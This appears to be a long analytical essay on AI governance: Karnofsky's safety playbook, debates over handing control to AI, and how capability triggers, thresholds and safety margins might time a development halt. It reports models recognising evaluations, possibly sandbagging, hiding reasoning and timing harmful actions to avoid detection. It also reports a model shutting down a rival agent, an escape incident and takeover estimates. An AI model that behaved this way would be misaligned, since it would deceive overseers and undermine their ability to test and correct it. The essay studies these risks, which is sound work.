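Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy whose wife is Anthropic's president, thinks things could go well without any single decisive act. In his view, developers first have to make safe AI that is roughly as capable as people. Even after some know how to do this, others may still deploy a dangerous system, which he calls the deployment problem. He hopes careful developers and governments will cooperate until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them.

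This might start with a few leading companies adopting a voluntary safety standard. Companies that refused would get a worse reputation and find it harder to attract staff and customers, so more of them would join. Governments could later turn the standard into law, and the US could press other countries to follow it. Meanwhile, the careful companies would use their AIs for alignment research, monitoring and gathering evidence of danger, and a small lead could grow into a large one. (Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to strategies in which the "good actors" race ahead.)

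Karnofsky calls this a playbook rather than a plan, because each part helps even if the others fail. The parts are alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and security against theft. If the risk of catastrophe started at 50 percent and each part removed a fifth of the remaining risk, all four would reduce it to about 20 percent. If one part achieved nothing, the other three would still reduce it to about 26 percent. In the four-step plan, if any step fails completely, the whole plan fails.

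So far, competition has weakened standards more than they have restrained it. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The Straits Times reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Karnofsky expected standards to be loose and easy to game, but thought they could still change how companies behave.

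A majority of careful AIs may not be enough if one careless AI can release a virus that a thousand careful ones can't contain. Karnofsky considers this plausible but doesn't expect it. His approach also leaves room for force. He says the US might use sanctions, cyberwarfare or "even more drastic measures" to enforce standards abroad, which could look a lot like a pivotal act to the country targeted. It would differ in that a government would be enforcing rules that many others had already accepted.

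### Who would be in charge afterwards

Karnofsky's approach and the pivotal act would both leave very powerful AI in the world. In late 2026, people in the industry began to argue openly about whether such AI should be in charge. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI and let it decide the species' future.

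Dean Ball of OpenAI had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard, adapted as *The Silent Consensus*. He thinks many people in the industry expect human primacy to end, though they rarely say so. It could happen without anyone choosing it. If a company's AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates money better than people can, human managers only slow the company down, and its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI run it. If every company does this, people lose control of the economy, and perhaps of politics too.

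Ball wants people to stay in charge. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* objects that his remedies, which include limiting knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, would create a monopoly at everyone else's expense. Pivotal acts raise the same worry about concentrated power.

In November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that a view of this kind was common inside Anthropic. The evidence included an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. None of this establishes how common the view is. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the rival executives in the Axios story were largely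 repeating a line that often comes from OpenAI.

*The Checklist* (2024), by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, suggests staying near the frontier, having AI of about human level do much of the safety research, and leaving any remaining problems to automated systems once AI is broadly superhuman. This is a milder version because it hands over research rather than government. But if people can no longer follow the research that keeps AI under control, they may soon lose control.

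Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the claim about him absurd. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes, he writes that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compares it to autocracy, which he thinks would be illegitimate even if it made better decisions. He distinguishes this from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, which he often favours. He is more cautious about AI building AI, and says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

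Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial, and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knows of. Leike has also disavowed handoverism. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

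Rejecting a handover is easier than explaining how people would stay in charge. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has given one of the more detailed explanations. He would use AI to monitor AI, and keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. But he says the current path won't achieve this. Mowshowitz adds that Barak's approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

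Mowshowitz sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". As far as he can tell, every proposed alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to last. Ball's example of the company shows why stability is hard to achieve. Anyone who keeps people in charge of decisions will tend to lose to someone who doesn't, so people can stay in charge only if something stops their competitors from handing decisions to AI.

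A guard AI might block any rival superintelligence and leave people to make nearly all their own decisions, but they couldn't remove it if they came to regret building it. Some would call this human control, and others would call it a handover to AI. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to a handover at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. People would then have to stop well below the level a pivotal act requires and hold everyone else to the same limit without a guard AI.

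## Recognising a dangerous capability level

Stopping AI development at a chosen point requires recognising when AI has reached it. The usual tool is a trigger, a test result at which a developer or government has agreed in advance to act. For a safe stopping point, the agreed action is a halt, and the trigger must be set somewhat below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, because tests are imprecise and stopping takes time. Most triggers companies have adopted so far lead to extra precautions instead of a halt.

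### How to make a trigger

Someone designing a trigger starts from a harm, such as an amateur releasing an engineered virus, and works out which abilities would let AI bring it about. In this case, the AI would have to guide an untrained person through difficult laboratory work and help when a step went wrong. Nobody can safely test the dangerous work itself, so testers look for harmless tasks that need the same abilities.

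The next step is to choose the score that triggers action. Suppose 1 amateur in 20 can complete the harmless task with only the internet, and a government considers a model too dangerous if it raises this to 1 in 5. The government tests the model with 20 amateurs. If it acts only when at least four succeed, a model exactly at the limit has a 41 percent chance of being missed by chance. If it acts when at least two succeed, that chance falls to 7 percent, but a model that gives no help at all will trigger action 26 percent of the time. A larger trial would reduce both errors, but it would cost more and take longer, and developers now release new models every few weeks.

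The designer also has to decide who judges the result and what happens next. A developer knows its model best but loses money if development stops. Outside evaluators don't have that financial incentive, but they see only what the developer shows them. The agreement should also state what happens when the result is unclear, which is common near a threshold.

The harm from automated AI research is less direct. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind on the risk that models able to speed up AI progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". No harmless task can be tested as a substitute for that outcome, so companies try to measure how much of the research AI can do, or how fast their models are improving.

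### Thresholds for risk, capability and computing

A trigger can be based on something other than a model's abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be, a capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do, and a compute threshold limits how much computing may go into training a model before extra rules apply.

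Other industries already use risk thresholds. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK, regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. Limits like these are defined directly in terms of the harm people care about. The people who set them also have to decide how much risk to accept before they know which answer would suit them.

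Nobody can measure the risk well enough. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone causes a pandemic with a certain model's help, and expects 100 people a year to try. Each attempt can then have at most about a one in a million chance of success. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the government would need to run about three million harmless test attempts without a single success. In practice it would have to rely on expert judgement, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They also warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates.

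Capabilities are easier to test than risk. They are also a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used to train a model, because a small model trained with better methods can be more dangerous than a large one. But developers can measure and forecast training compute early, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to place stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

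Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the models that need a closer look, and capability thresholds to make most of the decisions. Risk thresholds would help set the capability thresholds. This is sensible for deciding whether to release a model. But a capability test can only find a dangerous ability once a model has it, so a halt may have to rely more on compute limits, which a later section covers as law.

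### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky, who favours letting careful developers outnumber careless ones, has also tried to work out which abilities should count. He calls them tripwires. If a model has one, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model if it doesn't. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six:

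- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- dramatically improving the hacking operations of a moderately resourced state programme
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
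- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up.

He chose abilities that might arrive fairly soon and could do enormous damage. As a rough guide, he looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He also left out dangers that cheap measures could remove, since those measures don't require an elaborate agreement. These criteria are strict enough to exclude large-scale fraud. AI could help fraudsters a great deal, but early losses would probably push banks to improve their defences before the damage became extreme.

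Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. For a weapons tripwire, the limit eval might test whether the model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Most tests, such as answering questions about biology, are much easier. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. If a model passes the limit eval, no harder practical test remains, and Karnofsky thinks people should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability.

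This rule assigns the burden of proof correctly, though it is expensive. Karnofsky offers the list as a sketch and expects further analysis to change it. His last tripwire matters most for a halt, because automated AI research could quickly produce all the other abilities.

### What the companies count as automated AI research

The leading companies all have thresholds for automated AI research, but they define them differently. Some definitions are based on automation, meaning how much of the work AI can do without people, and others on acceleration, meaning how much faster AI makes progress. AI can meet one kind of definition without meeting the other. For example, AI that still needs constant direction might double a company's pace of progress.

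Anthropic used to have a threshold of each kind. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling counts better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold is now reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development more thoroughly and make its models harder to steal by then, but it doesn't promise to stop development.

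OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. At Critical, the company would halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, instead gave the example of a model that finds and confirms, by itself, a way to double computing efficiency.

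OpenAI estimates that its agents did 3.1 days of work for each human day in August 2026, which suggests that the High description has been met or nearly met. But a day of agent work may be worth less than a day of a good engineer's work, and the framework gives no way to convert one into the other.

Google DeepMind's framework, as of February 2025, has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The acceleration threshold is a substantial speed-up in AI progress, for example a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The original 2024 version used the example of a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress. The automation threshold is the ability to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google DeepMind listed both thresholds as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026. FutureSearch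 gives a probability of roughly 31 percent that Google DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

A company that doubled its pace would reach Anthropic's threshold and come near DeepMind's example, but would be far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. The three definitions also use different baselines. If governments wanted everyone to stop at the same point, they would have to choose one definition and one starting year.

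### A proposal for common thresholds

The Institute for Progress paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, write guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress. The guidelines would set common thresholds for unacceptable risk when AI does AI research, and minimum levels of human oversight. They would also contain "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a certain capability or risk level leads to a particular safeguard or a decision about release.

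If a risk threshold were crossed, there would be no automatic halt, but the government and companies would consider moving researchers and computing power from the dangerous research to safety work, defences against misuse, and wider use of existing AI. The Institute for Progress stresses that automation doesn't yet justify such steps, and that companies need not follow the guidelines exactly. It thinks most of the value comes from planning the response beforehand.

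The proposal leaves CAISI to work out the numbers with companies and outside experts. It lists information that would help, including how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people, how often people review each kind of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A threshold based on such figures would be harder to argue about than one based on "dramatic" acceleration. To do this work, CAISI would need at least $84 million a year and staff inside the companies.

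Fist and Khan think concrete thresholds could also help opposing camps agree. Someone who believes AI can't speed up research tenfold gives up little by agreeing to act if it does, and someone who fears it will gets a commitment to act. This works best while a threshold is still far away, because once a company is close to it, everybody can see who will lose out.

### How Anthropic reached its line

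Anthropic's own threshold had its first real test within months. In the August risk report, the company judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate". A test saturates when models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from an even stronger one.

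METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risk, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also quotes METR's overall estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

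An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is above or below a threshold of 2. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic would then have reached its threshold if all of the acceleration counts, but not if only AI's part does.

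In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed it by the time of the investigation. Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the decision on the company's expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a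 single model and the other is about where research is heading.

Anthropic was right to rely on a forecast. Measuring a growth rate takes months of data, and progress continues in the meantime. METR dates the change of pace to about October 2025, 13 months before the filing. AI was probably not the main cause of the change at first. At double the earlier pace, Anthropic made about 26 months' worth of progress in those 13 months. A halt that waited for a measured growth rate would therefore begin very late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and another company with the same evidence could have forecast that it was still safely below the threshold.

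### When tests give the wrong answer

Once models scored near the maximum on the concrete tests, people had to rely on weaker evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. One weakness was the evidence from Anthropic's survey of its own staff.

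Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be far higher than the gain in overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be roughly right. If AI made 55 percent of the research 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the research as a whole would go about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2). People may also be bad at judging their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, if that means AI helps staff as much as working four times faster without it would. Anthropic warns that an eightfold rise in lines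 of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Benchmarks can also make AI look more capable than it is. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers are a small sample, but the test is close to Karnofsky's idea of a limit eval, and it measures the judgement that coding tests leave out. The result is consistent with METR's finding that AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

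The more dangerous mistake is to miss an ability that a model has. Testers may miss one because they give the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions to avoid detection, but got so little out of the model that it had limited confidence in the result. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, recommends assuming that future models do have this ability. The forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do, so a company may be able to do things with a model that an outside tester never sees.

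### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI's Astra has the same problem and could spot tests about half the time.

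The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. To learn that, testers also need to know how often it suspects one in ordinary use. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of real tasks, it will probably behave much the same in both. If it suspects one in only 5 percent of real tasks, the tests mostly show how it acts when it thinks people are watching, and good results are weak evidence of how it acts in the other 95 percent.

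Suspicion of being tested could also spoil capability tests, because a model might deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having an AI grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The company thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks this may stop being true just when it matters most. The UK institute's finding that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning gives some reason for concern. Anthropic's August report lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger hidden abilities.

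All this makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be, though it isn't evidence that current models are hiding a catastrophic ability. A high score is as reliable as before, because a model without the skill can't score well unless it cheats.

### Models the public can't see

A trigger based on public models can go off months late. METR's investigation covered three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, all more capable than any public model. Progress had visibly accelerated in these internal models. From public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos had brought a single jump and that progress was otherwise steady. As late as August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration.

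Outsiders therefore need access to unreleased models, but the evidence they gain may stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he replies that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

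That's a fair reason not to publish everything, although it also suits Anthropic commercially. It's a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from a government that has to decide on a halt. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Voluntary access also leaves out companies that refuse it, and METR's investigation covered only Anthropic.

### Thresholds that change as they come near

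A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's new February policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. By August, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons.

Some changes to thresholds are improvements. "Entry-level researcher" was a poor description of AI that writes most of a company's code but still can't choose a good project. A measured doubling of progress is closer to what people fear. Companies also learn which tests work. But anyone who rewrites a threshold after seeing the latest scores knows whether their model meets the new one. Readers can't tell whether the change is an honest correction or a convenient one, and the people who made it may not be sure either.

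A developer could deal with much of this by still judging each new model against the old wording for a year or so, and publishing both results. If the old threshold would require stopping and the new one wouldn't, the developer would have to explain why. It would be even safer for someone other than the developer to control the definition. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting risk thresholds.

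### When low risk depends on weak AI

Capability tests matter even when the main question is whether a model is well-behaved. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ITmedia, a Japanese news site, reported that Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent in an experiment where several agents competed in a shared workspace.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the new rating in October. METR's best guess was that catastrophic risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would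 detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reason for agreeing still matters for choosing where to stop. If a model has a 5 percent chance of attempting something catastrophic, and the attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the overall risk is 0.05 percent. If the next model is just as likely to try but would succeed half the time, the risk is 2.5 percent, fifty times as high.

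The argument that an AI is safe because it is weak stops holding as AI improves, and only capability tests can show when. If those tests are saturated or the model can hide its abilities, nobody will know that the argument has failed. A developer that relies on this argument should stop development while the tests can still show that the model is weak, and continue only once it has a different argument for safety.

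### Whether an imperfect trigger is worth having

Although triggers can fail in many ways, Karnofsky argues that companies shouldn't wait for perfect analysis before committing to protections, since they aren't waiting for it before building stronger models. Thorough research on each threshold could take years, and by then it might be too late to prevent the danger. People can start with an educated guess and improve it as they learn.

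A serious objection to triggers is that a bad one may be worse than none. Companies can point to a threshold they haven't reached as proof that all is well, and governments may relax. Suppose that without a trigger, people have a 30 percent chance of noticing the danger in time from general signs of trouble. With a trigger, they relax as long as it hasn't gone off, and that chance falls to 10 percent. A trigger that works half the time then gives a 55 percent chance of stopping in time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). One that works only a fifth of the time gives 28 percent, slightly worse than having no trigger.

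In this example, the trigger has to work at least 22 percent of the time to be worth having. That threshold would be lower if people treated the lack of an alarm as only weak evidence of safety and kept looking for other signs of danger. The July escape at OpenAI was such a sign, and so was the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's data. A government could agree to consider a halt after any of several warnings, such as a failed safety test, a serious incident or a doubling of research speed, so that a dangerous model would be missed only if it set off none of them. This would cause more false alarms, so the government would need to be able to lift a halt quickly when an alarm turned out to be false.

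## How large a safety margin to leave

A developer that tries to stop at the last safe moment will probably stop too late, because capability keeps growing between tests and people need time to confirm a worrying result, agree on a halt and shut down training runs. The margin also has to allow for the possibility that tests understate what a model can do.

### Computing the margin

Suppose capability doubles every D months, tests come every T months, and a halt takes effect L months after the test that triggers it. Suppose also that a model's true ability can be up to k times what the tests measure. In the worst case, a model scores just under the trigger and development continues. The next test comes T months later and the halt L months after that, by which time capability has grown by a factor of 2^((T + L)/D). The model was already up to k times as capable as it looked, so the trigger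 must lie below the dangerous threshold by a factor of

k × 2^((T + L)/D).

With illustrative values of T = 2, L = 1 and k = 2, the factor is 2 × 2^(3/4), or about 3.4, if capability doubles every four months. If it doubles every month, the factor is 2 × 2^3, or 16.

Calculating the safety margin requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, the trigger would be at about 48 hours with a four-month doubling time and at 10 hours with a one-month doubling time.

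According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and later put the figure at about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. That change raises the factor only from 2.7 to 3.6. The margin starts to grow quickly once the doubling time drops below the three months that testing and stopping take. At that point it also becomes very valuable to test and stop faster:

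| Capability doubles every | Factor if T + L is 3 months | Factor if T + L is 0.75 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 months | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 month | 16 | 3.4 |

The value of k is harder to reduce. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon were 66 hours, noise alone would make k 5.5, and the factor at a four-month doubling time would be about 9. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent. So people may know much more accurately how fast models are improving than how capable they are.

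Tests can also make AI look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and that the length of tasks AI could handle in real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. So k may be below 1 for messy work. Counting on that for hacking would be a mistake, because success there is usually clear-cut and a model can try many times.

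If the best estimate of the dangerous threshold could be too high by a factor of two, the margin has to double again, to about 6.7 or 32. The one-month reaction time is realistic only if the agreement to stop already exists. If governments started negotiating when the trigger was reached and took two years, the margin at a four-month doubling time would be about 180. In the example above, that would put the trigger at tasks of under an hour, a level that frontier models passed in 2025.

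### If growth speeds up

The formula holds only if capability doubles at a steady pace, and automated AI research may shorten the doubling time. Suppose a developer sets its trigger for a four-month doubling time, but the doubling time falls to one month halfway through the three months needed to test and stop. The developer needed a safety factor of 7.3 but used 3.4, so in the worst case capability reaches more than twice the dangerous level.

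Growth that speeds itself up is worse. If the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, three months contain about six and a half doublings, and the factor is about 175. Growth can't continue like that for long, because chips and experiments take time, but it would only have to last three months. METR's investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

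A developer that is unsure of the doubling time should lean towards the larger margin. If it leaves a 16-fold margin and the doubling time turns out to be four months, it stops nine months earlier than necessary. If it leaves a 3.4-fold margin and the doubling time turns out to be one month, it could end up at almost five times the dangerous level.

### What OpenAI's pretraining data show about pace

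Recent evidence that the pace can change comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text) before any post-training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

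In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple depends on the fit, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

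Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. If developers agreed never to go below 0.70, and testing and stopping took three months, they would have to start testing by about 0.74 at the new rate, compared with 0.706 at the old one.

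None of this means that capability now doubles seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

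Models can improve without their loss falling. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from 19 reasoning models with public weights that models with the same loss still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open models did overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit on loss pushed all their effort into post-training. Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than its capabilities warrant. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable.

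Loss began falling faster in early 2026, but general measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll reports that METR researchers have a tentative explanation: models also differ in how well they use extra text to work through a problem, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. Loss for Anthropic's own models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

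The cause of the break affects whether the new rate will last. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years of delayed gains at once. If so, the new rate may not last. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic's recent doubling of pace could also be a one-off gain from large-scale reasoning training, a gain OpenAI had already made in 2024.

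These explanations are plausible, and they are good reasons not to extrapolate a sevenfold speed-up into 2027. They are less reassuring for someone setting a margin, because a delayed gain that arrives all at once can push a model past a threshold just as automated research can. Anyone who set a loss-based trigger in January 2026 from the previous three years' trend would have left far too little room.

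### The surgical pause

A surgical pause is a halt that begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader's lead over its closest rival. If that rival is two years behind, the leader waits for just under two years and then continues. Safety researchers can work throughout the halt with the most advanced models that are still safe to keep, and the leader never falls behind. One company could in principle do this without any agreement.

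The plan depends on how close AI is to the dangerous threshold and how long the lead is, and nobody knows either number. If an estimate of the threshold is as likely to be too high as too low, a developer that stops exactly at that estimate has a 50 percent chance of stopping too late. If a company plans a twelve-month halt because it believes it is twelve months ahead, but its lead is really eight months, it will lose the lead four months before the halt is due to end. It may not notice, because its rival's best model may be unreleased.

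Supporters reply that developers should be conservative about both numbers. Developers would then stop earlier and plan for a shorter lead, which would make the pause much less surgical.

But stopping earlier may lose less time than it seems to. Suppose a company is six months short of the dangerous threshold and its rival is twelve months behind it. If the company continues for six months and then pauses for twelve, the rival reaches the threshold in 18 months. If the company stops today, the rival still takes 18 months, or longer if it had been copying the company's advances. However, by stopping today the company gives up six months of improvement in the models its safety researchers use, and the rival overtakes it after a year unless it resumes.

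### Christiano's case for slowing early

Paul Christiano gave three Hinton Lectures in November 2026. In the version he published with Wiblin, he argues that AI developers should probably slow down now, so that they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters most. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

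Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk within six to twelve months. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He puts the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers go at full speed without precautions. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 50 percent chance of takeover multiplied by a one in three chance of superintelligence is about 17 percent. Christiano says that his estimates are subjective and that no quantitative model exists to replace them.

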